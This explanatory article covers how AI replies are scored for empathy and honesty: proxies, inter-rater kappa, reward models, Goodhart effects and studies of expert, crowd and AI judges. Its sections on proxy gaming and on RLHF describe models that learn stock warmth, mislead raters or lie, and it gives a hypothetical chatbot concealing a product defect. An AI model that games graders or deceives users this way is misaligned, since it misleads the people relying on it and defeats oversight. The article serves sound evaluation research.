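# Grading AI outputs on honesty and empathy: how raters score them, how scores are gamed, and who has better access to the graders

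## What does it mean to grade honesty or empathy?

Companies that build AI chatbots, and researchers who study them, regularly score the chatbots' answers for qualities such as honesty and empathy. They use the scores to compare systems, decide whether a new version is ready for release and, increasingly, train the next one. Graders cannot observe either quality directly in a text, so they score signs of it, such as a sentence that acknowledges how someone feels or a hedge where the evidence is weak. An answer can show these signs without being honest or empathetic.

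Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on that training method, gives two possible replies to a user who says they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. The replies give nearly identical practical advice. The warm one opens with "That sounds really stressful, and it's a normal reaction", suggests a single practice run followed by rest, and ends by asserting that being calm will matter more than cramming. The blunt one tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking.

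A rater can see that the warm reply paraphrases the user's panic, treats the feeling as reasonable (validation) and makes a confident claim about what will help. The rater cannot see whether the model internally represents that claim as true or only produced it as a likely continuation of the preceding text. The reply's effect on the user is also hidden from the rater. The user may sleep well, feel patronised or walk in underprepared.

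Hedged wording does not reliably show that a model is uncertain. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* that a model can assign high probability to the words "I'm not sure" because they are common in that context. It can also be split between several answers, each of which it would phrase with complete confidence. They also claim that language models cannot introspect, but the point does not depend on that stronger claim.

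### Constructs, proxies and two kinds of error

A *construct* is the quality a grader wants to measure, and a *proxy* is the visible sign the grader scores in its place. Social scientists have used this distinction for decades, because ideology and democracy are no easier to observe than empathy. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI evaluation should adopt their procedure, which is to take a broad, contested everyday concept, narrow it to an explicit definition, and build an instrument (guidelines, a scoring rule, a set of trained raters) that produces the scores. For empathy, someone would have to decide whether the word means understanding a person's feelings, sharing them or only responding suitably, then identify the features of a text that indicate the chosen meaning, and then write instructions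 for raters.

Developers have often asked raters to score qualities without defining them. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues quote an influential 2022 paper in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Scores gathered this way still measure something, but it has no written definition.

Scores can contain two kinds of error. Random error makes repeated scores of the same item inconsistent, while systematic error pushes scores away from the construct in a constant direction. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) connects random error with *reliability* and systematic error with *validity*. For grading, inter-rater reliability matters most, which is the extent to which different raters give the same answer the same score.

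A score can be highly reliable and have no validity. Suppose a scoring rule awards one point for any sentence that names the user's feeling, and two raters apply it to a hundred replies from a chatbot that opens every message with "That sounds really stressful". Both raters award the point every time, even when the user was sharing good news, so they agree perfectly but have measured only the presence of a stock phrase.

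Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose that a valid grader's verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the quality being graded, and change when even a small edit does. They tested seven AI judges, language models that score answers in place of human raters, on whether a scientific claim overreaches its evidence, a quality closely related to honesty. With the judges set to comparable levels of steadiness, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed under only 31.9% of the relevant ones. The judges were worse at noticing that a claim had lost a hedge or gained an unsupported intensifier than at noticing that it now covered more cases. This weakness is the more worrying one for anyone who wants to grade honesty, although the experiment covers only one quality and provides no direct evidence about human raters.

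The usual way to check an AI judge is to correlate its scores with human ones. Chehbouni and colleagues object that this check is only as good as the human scores, which may not measure the intended quality. Chen and colleagues offer some support for this objection. Statistical predictors that used only the surface form of answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of choices between chatbot answers, while guessing between two answers would reproduce about half. Agreement among AI judges is even weaker evidence. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European human-rights cases, three AI judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but their scores followed a pattern the models shared rather than the human consensus.

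### Three ways to grade an answer

**Choosing between two answers.** A rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. This is quick, and raters don't have to agree on what a "4 out of 5" for empathy looks like, but the result doesn't show why a rater chose a reply. A rater who picks Lambert's warm reply may have liked the validation, the extra length or the suggestion of a practice run. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

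When raters score on a scale, they give each answer a number, often from 1 to 5. The number's meaning depends on instructions that vary from study to study, even though it looks more informative than a choice between answers. Chehbouni and colleagues trace this variation in SummEval, a benchmark of written summaries. The original annotators scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later researchers who tested AI judges on the same benchmark used scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, showed the judge one summary at a time or a pair, and in one case supplied no definition of fluency. Instructions for scoring empathy are unlikely to be more consistent.

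**Checking rubric criteria.** A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often weighted, which a rater checks one by one. Anyone can inspect the list, and *CDRRM* (2026) presents rubrics as a transparent alternative to opaque scores learned from pairs of answers. Raters can still err consistently in one direction. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed 210 short science answers, each with a ten-item checklist, so that the correct verdict on every item was known in advance. Zhu replaced many of the missing items with a decoy sentence on the same sub-topic. The AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, returned usable verdicts on 180 answers. It credited 10.4% of the absent items and rejected only 0.1% of the present ones, so almost all its errors were lenient.

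Zhu's experiment also shows how a reliability figure can mislead. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was almost the same for the judge's verdicts (0.5223) as for the error-free ones (0.5231), and only a comparison with known correct verdicts reveals the judge's leniency. In simulations that held the judge's error rate fixed, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. A low or high value may therefore reflect the variation among the answers more than the grader's accuracy.

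### From ratings to a training signal

Developers use ratings to describe finished systems and, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), to change models. The process Lambert sets out begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers collect pairs of its answers, and raters mark the one they prefer in each pair.

Asking people to rate every answer produced during training would be far too slow, so developers fit a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the raters' choices. It takes a message and an answer and returns a single number, r. In the standard version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their two numbers:

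P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers get the same score from the reward model, the predicted odds that a rater prefers either one are even. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 2 gives it about 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. This procedure uses no definition of honesty or empathy. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the score reflects whatever aspects of the answer the raters were responding to.

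In the last stage, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the original model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how each update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

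An AI judge can replace people at more than one point. It can choose between the paired answers, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that this costs a tenth as much as human labelling. An AI judge can also replace the reward model during training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a collection of human preference data, also describes training "generative" reward models that write a critique of an answer before scoring it. Finally, an AI judge can grade the finished system. A developer who uses similar judges for training and for the final grade risks repeating the same error at both points, with no other check in between to expose it.

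*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities: what developers truly want, such as a correct answer; what human raters with limited time approve; and what the reward model predicts they would approve. Training raises the predicted approval. Whether it also raises the quality developers want depends on how closely the prediction matches the raters' actual approval, and how closely that approval matches what developers want.

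### Goodhart's law, with numbers

The general worry goes back to a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How much value the measure loses depends on the circumstances, as a small calculation shows.

Let an answer's rating be R = Q + S, where Q is the quality the grader wants and S is surface appeal, such as warmth of tone or polish. Measure each as a distance from the average answer, so that both centre on zero, and assume for now that they are independent and normally distributed. The expected quality of an answer with rating R is then

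E[Q | R] = R × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(S))

where the variance, var, expresses how widely each component differs from one answer to another. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the same formula for reward models. Its logic is simple: a high rating has to come from somewhere, and on average it comes from each component in proportion to how much that component varies.

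Suppose the variance of quality, var(Q), is 1 and the variance of surface appeal, var(S), is 3. These values are illustrative; nobody has measured them for empathy. Answers rated 4 points above average would then be, on average, 1 point higher in quality, which is what the grader wanted, and 3 points higher in surface appeal. Under these assumptions, selecting for higher ratings always raises expected quality, but by only a quarter as much as it raises the ratings.

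The assumption of independence is doubtful for honesty in particular. If a user's plan is bad, the reply that pleases most may well be the less honest one, in which case Q and S are negatively related. The share then becomes (var(Q) + c) / (var(Q) + var(S) + 2c), where c is the covariance of the two, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. With the same variances as before:

| Correlation of Q and S | Covariance c | Share of a rating gain that is quality | Expected quality at a rating of +4 |
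|---|---|---|---|
| +0.58 | +1 | 1/3 | +1.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | +1 |
| −0.29 | −0.5 | 1/6 | +0.67 |
| −0.58 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.87 | −1.5 | −1/2 | −2 |

At a covariance of −1, selection on ratings buys no quality. Beyond that point it buys answers that are worse than average.

A negative relation between quality and appeal does not always do damage. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove their version of the formula for the case in which the goal varies more than the discrepancy between goal and measure. Quality then always rises with the rating, and a negative relation can even increase the share. If the two variances in the example are swapped, a covariance of −1 raises the share from 75% to 100%. The harm in the table therefore requires both that quality and appeal conflict and that answers differ mainly in appeal. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct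 a case without normal distributions, in which extreme discrepancies are common and tend to accompany low quality, so increasingly strong selection for high ratings drives quality to its minimum.

Experiments suggest that real reward models depart from the simple case as well. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised answers to score well on the smaller models. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, which independent, normally distributed noise cannot produce. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the smaller models' training data. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

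### Gaming with and without intent

*Proxy gaming* means raising the score on the proxy without a matching rise in the construct. The definition leaves out motive because two different processes produce this result. One is deliberate. A medical student who knows that examiners award a mark for acknowledging the patient's distress may memorise a suitable sentence and say it to everyone.

A model can game a score without knowing how it is scored or trying to raise the score. In best-of-n sampling, the simplest method that Gao and colleagues used, a model writes n answers to the same message and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The model does not change and receives no information about the scoring, yet the answers that are kept have more surface appeal, as in the calculation above. Reinforcement learning also changes the model, making it more likely to produce answers like the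 ones that scored well. A model trained this way may open with "That sounds really stressful" because such openings scored well, without representing anywhere that a rater was looking for them.

Gao and colleagues treat active manipulation of the proxy as a separate category. In 2022 they judged their models, which belonged to the GPT-3 family, too weak for it, but expected that more capable systems might one day manipulate a proxy on purpose. Even without such manipulation, their models' proxy scores diverged from the quality the proxy was meant to measure. High scores alone cannot show whether a model is manipulating the proxy deliberately or the scores have diverged without it.

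Wen and colleagues distinguish misleading behaviour that researchers deliberately train into a model from misleading behaviour that emerges from ordinary RLHF. They call the second kind "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it, which leaves open what, if anything, the model aims at. The difference matters for detection. A technique that reads a model's internal activity identified a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on the misleading answers that ordinary training had produced. The difference also limits what examinations of people can teach about AI. Coached candidates show which proxies are easy to fake and how examiners respond, but their motives are not evidence about a model that training has merely selected for high scores.

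## How consistently do raters score empathy?

The simplest way to check inter-rater reliability is to count how often two raters give identical scores. However, if both raters use the same score for nearly every reply, they will often match by chance, and the count doesn't distinguish small disagreements from large ones. *Weighted kappa* corrects for chance agreement and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

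### Weighted kappa, worked through

Suppose two raters score ten replies on how strongly each one communicates an understanding of the user's feelings, with 0 for no understanding, 1 for weak and 2 for strong.

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rater B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
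| Squared difference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The raters match on seven replies out of ten. The squared differences add up to 6, an average of 0.6 per reply. To estimate what chance alone would produce, pair each of rater A's ten scores with each of rater B's ten. Across those 100 pairs the squared difference averages 1.2. Weighted kappa compares the two averages:

κ = 1 − observed / expected = 1 − 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5

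A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Reply 10 accounts for most of the reduction in kappa. If rater B had given it a score of 1, the raters would still match on seven replies, but kappa would rise to 0.73.

Quadratically weighted kappa can be low when the replies differ little, even if the raters usually agree. If each rater gives nine replies a 2 and one reply a 1, but they choose different replies for the 1, they match on eight out of ten and kappa is −0.11. Kappa also falls when one rater is more generous than the other. If rater A gives five replies a 0 and five a 1, and rater B scores every reply one point higher, they rank the replies identically, but kappa is only 0.33.

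### Experts, crowd workers and an AI judge

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, used this statistic to compare experts, crowd workers and AI judges on the same 200 conversations. In each conversation, one party describes a personal problem and the other offers support. People wrote all the supportive messages, so applying the study's figures to chatbot replies assumes that raters judge empathy as consistently there as in human writing. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in February 2026 (Northwestern University, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications*, 2026), and the 2025 preprint reports results for each criterion.

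The researchers drew 50 conversations from each of four datasets. Each dataset has its own framework of questions, with 21 questions in total.

| Framework | Conversations | Questions | Scale | Mean kappa among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Chats between crowd workers about an emotional situation | 3 | 5 points | 0.41 |
| EPITOME | Reddit posts about mental health, each with a reply | 3 | 3 points | 0.46 |
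| Perceived Empathy | A personal situation and one written reply | 9 | 7 points | 0.60 |
| Lend an Ear | Live chats about a problem at work | 6 | 5 points | 0.55 |

The three experts, who also co-wrote the study, were two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Each expert gave 1,050 ratings, answering all 21 questions for the relevant conversations. The crowd ratings came mostly from the original datasets. Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) performed similarly, and the main analysis used only Gemini.

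Pairs of experts agreed with a median kappa of 0.58. The AI judge's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, and the crowd's was 0.33. (The preprint's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but the median of the 21 values the preprint reports is 0.33.) The crowd came closer to the experts than the AI judge did on only three questions, about fluency, relevance and the expression of warmth.

The AI judge had an easier test than the experts, so its 0.60 does not show that it was more reliable than an expert. Kumar and colleagues compared the experts with one another individually but compared the AI judge with the median of all three, which is easier to match because it smooths out individual quirks. They also gave the AI judge three conversations that experts had already scored, as examples of how these experts used the scale, while the experts had only a brief overview of each framework. In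 communication research, coders usually practise together until they agree, so Kumar and colleagues regard 0.58 as a lower bound on what experts could achieve.

Crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that untrained raters give the supporter credit for good intentions. The crowd's kappa may therefore be low partly because they scored generously, like the second rater in the last example above, who ranked the replies correctly but scored each one a point too high.

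Crowd workers sometimes read a message in the opposite sense from the experts, which generosity alone does not explain. The experts marked one supporter's "Yea, we all wish things were different..." as dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody has. One of four crowd workers agreed, but the other three read it as validation, encouragement to say more, and a demonstration of understanding, respectively. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts judged dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. The experts never disagreed with each other in this way.

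*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which lay participants reliably identified replies that met expert criteria as more expressive of empathy. Lay readers may be able to tell which of two replies is better but still disagree with experts about its score.

Treating the experts as the standard is also problematic. In the Perceived Empathy data, support-seekers, the people who had described their problems, rated how the replies made them feel. On six of the nine questions, crowd ratings were closer to theirs (median kappa 0.33) than expert ratings were (0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that crowd workers and support-seekers may share a tendency to score politely, which would raise kappa without any common insight into empathy. Even so, the experts' 0.11 is very low. Experts who agree with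 one another may be measuring how well a message follows a theory of good support rather than whether its recipient felt understood.

### Why agreement depends on the criterion

Agreement varies widely from question to question, which the averages don't show. The table gives the median kappa for pairs of experts, then how closely the crowd and the AI judge agree with the experts' median rating.

| Criterion | What the rater looks for | Among experts | Crowd | AI judge |
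|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | Suggestions or offers of help | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Explorations | An attempt to explore the person's experience | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Encouraging elaboration | Questions that invite the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Empathy (one overall question) | Understanding of the person's feelings | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Dismissing emotions | Brushing the person's feelings aside | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
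| Demonstrating understanding | Paraphrase that shows understanding | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Interpretations | Communicated understanding of the person's feelings | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

Experts agreed most on acts that are visible in the text, such as a question that invites someone to say more. They agreed less when they had to decide whether the supporter had understood, because a transcript does not record what the supporter was thinking.

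This explanation fits most of the table, but three experts are a small group. On Interpretations, two of them agreed at 0.62, while the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. The third expert apparently read the question differently, so the low median may come as much from loose wording as from the difficulty of inferring understanding.

The AI judge agreed least with the experts on whether a reply dismissed someone's feelings. Its agreement on that question was only 0.17, compared with a median of 0.60 across all the questions. A developer using an AI judge to screen a chatbot would want it to catch dismissive replies, but could miss this weakness by looking only at the median.

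Separate questions can also measure overlapping qualities. In the Perceived Empathy framework, raters answer six questions about how far a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen, and three about support, advice and effort. For eight of the nine questions, an expert's ratings on the others predicted more than 90% of the variation, so the nine scores contain much less information than they appear to.

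The criteria that raters agree on most may also be the easiest to satisfy by formula, though this is an inference that Kumar and colleagues did not test. A chatbot that ends every message with "Do you want to tell me more about that?" will get credit for encouraging elaboration, whatever the user wrote, and one that never gives advice will avoid the penalty for unsolicited advice. Raters agree less on whether a chatbot has accurately paraphrased a person's situation, which requires using what that person wrote. A developer who keeps only the reliable criteria could end up with a rubric that rewards formulaic replies, and AI replies to distressed users already tend to follow a template.

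Experts offer some protection, because they judge both whether a supporter does something and how well. One Reddit reply asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" All three experts scored this as weak exploration because it was superficial and put the work of support back on the person asking for help, but the crowd worker gave it the highest possible score. A stock question may also do some good, since people sometimes want to say more.

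Rewording a rubric can make AI judges agree much more closely. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote a rubric for emotional support so that judges could count features of a conversation. The spread between strong AI judges' scores fell by 85%, and their scores became identical in 19 of 20 cases. A weak judge hardly improved. The experiment provides no evidence that the strong judges' more consistent scores were also more valid.

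### Ratings in medical examinations

Medical schools have scored empathy for longer than AI developers have. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students move through short timed stations. Many stations use *simulated patients*, actors trained to play a case, who can report how the encounter felt. Evidence from these exams applies to AI only by analogy, because examiners also see the student's face and hear their voice.

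*Examiner and simulated patient ratings of empathy* (Wright, McKendree and colleagues, 2014) reports on 133 final-year students at a British medical school. At four stations that tested communication, a clinical examiner and the simulated patient independently rated each student's empathy from 1 to 5. The two groups of raters gave nearly the same average scores (3.69 and 3.64). Their agreement was 0.645 on the intraclass correlation, a statistic much like the version of weighted kappa described above. Agreement ranged from 0.75 at a station about a colleague's conduct to 0.50 at one on assessing suicide risk. The actors who played the patients had long experience with the school's students and received yearly training, unlike ordinary crowd workers.

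Wright and colleagues compared empathy ratings with penalty points, which students collect for poor clinical performance. More empathic students had fewer penalty points at the same communication stations (a correlation of −0.54). This is hard to interpret because the examiner who gave the penalty points also gave half of the empathy ratings, and a good general impression of a student could have improved both. The correlation of −0.38 with performance in separate, longer examinations is more convincing because those involved real patients and different examiners, though it weakens to −0.29 without one extreme student. Empathy ratings had almost no relation (0.07) to performance at two stations on practical skills, which suggests that raters were not just rewarding students who were good at everything.

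Students rate their own empathy differently from how others rate it. For *Measuring empathy in OSCEs* (2025), Hepner, Cerutti and colleagues filmed 56 students in Geneva during a practice examination. Each student, the simulated patient and an experienced teacher who watched the recording rated the student's empathy from 1 to 10.

| Pair of ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Student and simulated patient | 0.16 |
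| Student and observer | 0.18 |
| Simulated patient and observer, overall score | 0.44 |
| Simulated patient and observer, five-item questionnaire | 0.63 |

Neither correlation with the students' own ratings was statistically significant. With only 56 students, the study could have missed a weak relationship. Two earlier studies that Hepner and colleagues cite found correlations of 0.23 and 0.19 between students' scores on a questionnaire about their own empathy and simulated patients' ratings. Kumar and colleagues found in their 2026 experiment that people often feel empathy but fail to express it. This may be one reason for the gap, since a rater who sees only the expression will score such a person low.

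Hepner and colleagues also used a standard scheme to count how often a student acknowledged a worry that the patient had expressed or hinted at. This count correlated at 0.56 with the observer's overall score but at only 0.27 with the simulated patient's. Posture, tone of voice and other non-verbal behaviour correlated at 0.68 with the observer's score and 0.40 with the patient's. The observer had helped to code the behaviour, which may have inflated her correlations. Still, the simulated patients seem to have responded to something that the coding scheme captured poorly. The support-seekers in the Perceived Empathy data similarly disagreed with the experts.

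### Human and AI replies to the same conversations

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark from the healthcare company Hippocratic AI and three American universities, compares how people and language models reply in emotional-support conversations. The researchers took 300 conversations, cut each off at a point where the supporter had to answer, and collected replies from both. Human raters then compared pairs of replies without knowing who or what had written them. AI judges also compared the replies, using a rubric with five dimensions.

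Two human raters chose the same reply 79.5% of the time, a human rater and an AI judge 78.7%, and two AI judges 85.9%. Unlike the kappas above, these percentages include agreement by chance, which makes them look much higher. If each reply in a pair were equally likely to win and raters could not declare a tie, the chance-corrected values would be about 0.59, 0.57 and 0.72. The value for two human raters is close to the agreement among the experts in Kumar and colleagues' study, although the raters here had the easier task of choosing between two replies.

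Agreement between human raters and AI judges dropped to 61.3% on pairs where the human raters were divided. When the AI judges disagreed with the human raters, they more often favoured warm but generic replies, such as an apology for how the user was feeling followed by "That sounds really tough."

The paper is inconsistent about whether human raters saw the rubric and whether they could declare a tie. If they didn't see the rubric, their agreement with the AI judges suggests that it matches ordinary preferences, but if they did, the agreement may only show that both followed the same instructions. Hippocratic AI also has a stake in the benchmark, on which its own model ranks second.

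### Is there a ceiling at 0.45?

Huang and colleagues propose that human agreement should no longer be the main test of an empathy measure. They argue that human ratings of subjective conversation level off at a correlation of about 0.45, so comparing a better instrument with them could never show that it is better. They propose three "certificates" instead: different families of AI judge should agree, findings should hold when other judges repeat the scoring, and the instrument should reproduce a known ranking of models by capability.

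The figure of 0.45 has weak support. The main text presents it as documented but gives no measurement or citation for it, though it cites work showing that agreement on conversational quality is often low. The other studies show that 0.45 is not a general limit. Experts reached a median quadratically weighted kappa of 0.58, and their correlation must have been at least that high, because this kappa cannot exceed the ordinary correlation between the same two sets of ratings. They exceeded 0.7 on visible acts, and examiners and trained actors reached 0.645. A value near 0.45 may describe untrained raters answering loosely worded questions, and better questions or training can raise it.

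Agreement among AI judges also doesn't show that their scores are valid. Huang and colleagues found correlations of 0.62 to 0.85 between pairs of AI judges on 74 human support conversations. The correlation between the judges' scores and the human participants' own ratings was about 0.40, or 0.15 using a statistic that handles tied scores better. They acknowledge that their three certificates cannot replace a trial in which people apply the same rubric, and that two of the certificates rely on the same panel of judges.

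### Do AI judges share expertise or habits?

Language models might agree with one another, and even with experts, because they learn from overlapping text, are trained in similar ways, and so respond to the same familiar phrases. Kumar and colleagues have some evidence against this. Their AI judge agreed with experts mainly on the questions where experts agreed with each other. Across the 21 questions, the judge's kappas with experts correlated at 0.67 with the experts' kappas with each other, compared with 0.17 for the crowd's. A judge with arbitrary habits would not produce that pattern, but one that detects stock phrases might, because the questions experts agree on are largely those with visible markers.

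AI judges seem to share some biases, though the evidence shows the direction of these biases more clearly than their size. In *HEART*, AI judges agreed with each other more than with people and tended to favour generic warmth. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026), three experts with psychiatric training and four AI judges scored ten replies to each of 1,000 mental-health conversations, nine from language models and one from a person. The AI judges ranked the models on empathy much as the experts did, with intraclass correlations for consistency between 0.84 and 0.91, but all four gave higher empathy scores, by 0.58 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale.

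Those correlations compare each model's average over 1,000 conversations, and averaging removes most of the disagreement about single replies. The squared errors reported by Badawi and colleagues imply that a judge's empathy score typically differed from the clinicians' by a little more than a point. The consistency figures are also uncertain because there were only nine models to rank. For one judge, the plausible range was 0.43 to 0.96. An AI judge of this kind may help a developer choose between two chatbots but still be a poor guide to whether a particular reply was empathic.

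AI judges can also agree that a behaviour changed but disagree about how much. When Huang and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to listen rather than solve problems, its score out of ten for restraint in giving advice rose by 3.46 points according to their main judge, a Claude model. It rose by 1.67 and 1.50 points according to two judges from other companies.

None of these four studies edited replies to test whether judges reward stock warmth or real attention to the user's situation, as Chen and colleagues did with scientific claims. Huang and colleagues came closest by checking their instrument on artificial models with known behaviour, where it confirmed 13 of 16 predictions. The same doubt applies to human experts, because two of the three in the study by Kumar and colleagues had trained together and may share habits. Such a shared habit would affect a few thousand ratings, whereas a developer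 can apply an AI judge's habit to every answer a model produces in training.

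## What can a rater tell about honesty from an answer?

Honesty is saying what one believes, and accuracy is believing or saying what is true. A rater can check a statement against a reference book, but the text doesn't show whether the model believes it. Researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs. For now, a model's belief means the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards a different one.

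### One sentence, honest or not

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked language models whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack, which it can't. The table shows four hypothetical models that differ in what they believe about this and in whether they say what they believe.

| | Statement matches belief | Statement contradicts belief |
|---|---|---|
| **True belief** (coughing doesn't work) | Honest and accurate: the model tells a user, "Coughing won't stop a heart attack." | A lie: in an advert for a breathing course, the model writes, "Coughing can stop a heart attack." |
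| **False belief** (coughing works) | An honest mistake: the model tells a user, "Coughing can stop a heart attack." | A lie that happens to be true: in an advert for an ambulance service, the model writes, "Coughing won't stop a heart attack." |

Each sentence appears twice, once as an honest statement and once as a lie. A rater with a medical textbook can check which sentence is true, but can't tell from either one whether the model believes it. A rater who scores truth as a proxy for honesty will therefore fail a model that makes an honest mistake and pass one that tries to lie but happens to say something true.

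Definitions of lying differ on whether that last case counts. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that it be accepted as true, so the ambulance advert counts as a lie. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines lying as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true", which seems to exclude the advert. Both definitions also require intent, which a rater can't determine from the text either.

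Raters can judge honesty better when they see more than the answer. Suppose a company's hidden instructions to a chatbot include the fact that a product has a defect, and the chatbot tells a customer that it has none. A rater who reads both the instructions and the reply has strong evidence of a lie. The customer doesn't have that evidence because they see only the reply.

### Scoring truth instead

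People can agree fairly well about what is true when questions are short and factual. *TruthfulQA* has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Lin and colleagues judged the models' answers themselves, using reference answers and a published source for each question. An outside researcher chose between a true and a false reference answer for 100 of the questions and disagreed with Lin and colleagues on 7.

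The benchmark counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always said "No comment" would get a perfect score. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored *informativeness*, which is whether an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. The best model in their main experiments, a version of GPT-3 with instructions that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A person who answered 250 of the questions was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%.

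Those figures describe the models of 2021, when larger models in the same family were generally less truthful. Lin and colleagues suggested that the larger models had learned popular misconceptions better. Ren and colleagues report that the trend later reversed in still larger models. The improvement may only mean that newer models know more, so it is not evidence that they are more willing to say what they believe.

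### Confident wording and missed errors

Even when raters only have to check facts, the tone of an answer affects how many errors they find. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023; ICLR 2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Other instructions varied the complexity of the language, and a baseline had none.

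Crowd workers who couldn't see the instruction marked whether each answer contained a factual error. Their guidelines were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table leaves out refusals.

| Tone of the answer | Errors marked by crowd workers | Errors marked by the researchers | Crowd rate as a share of the researchers' rate |
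|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The researchers counted the most errors in assertive answers, where crowd workers found the fewest. The same was true of a different kind of error, misrepresenting information the user had supplied. Crowd workers marked it in 8.5% of cautious answers and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers found it in 14.6% of cautious answers and 19.3% of assertive ones.

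The percentages in the last column aren't detection rates, because crowd workers may have marked some correct answers as wrong. The researchers' rates are also rough. If they divided their 300 answers evenly among the five types of instruction, each rate is based on about 60 answers, and the 24.6% on about 15 errors. They also knew what they were testing for. But these problems don't easily explain why the crowd's error counts fell as the researchers' rose.

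Cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Crowd workers nevertheless marked more errors in them than in the baseline answers, and a separate group gave them the lowest ratings for overall quality. Across all the answers, perceived assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that this doesn't show which causes the other, since good answers may sound more assured. If an assertive tone does raise ratings, raters will give lower ratings to answers that express real uncertainty and be more suspicious of their facts, and training on such ratings could make wrong answers more convincing.

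As an attention check in their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues showed some crowd workers answers that a model had written for a different question. The workers marked these answers as factually wrong more often than answers to the question asked, although their instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the question. The researchers suspect that people's general impression of an answer influences how they score it on each criterion. A rubric with a separate line for honesty may not prevent this.

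The answers came from models current in 2023, and the effect could be larger or smaller with today's models. AI judges may have the same problem, since the ones Chen and colleagues tested often missed changes in how confidently a claim was worded.

### How well do people detect lies?

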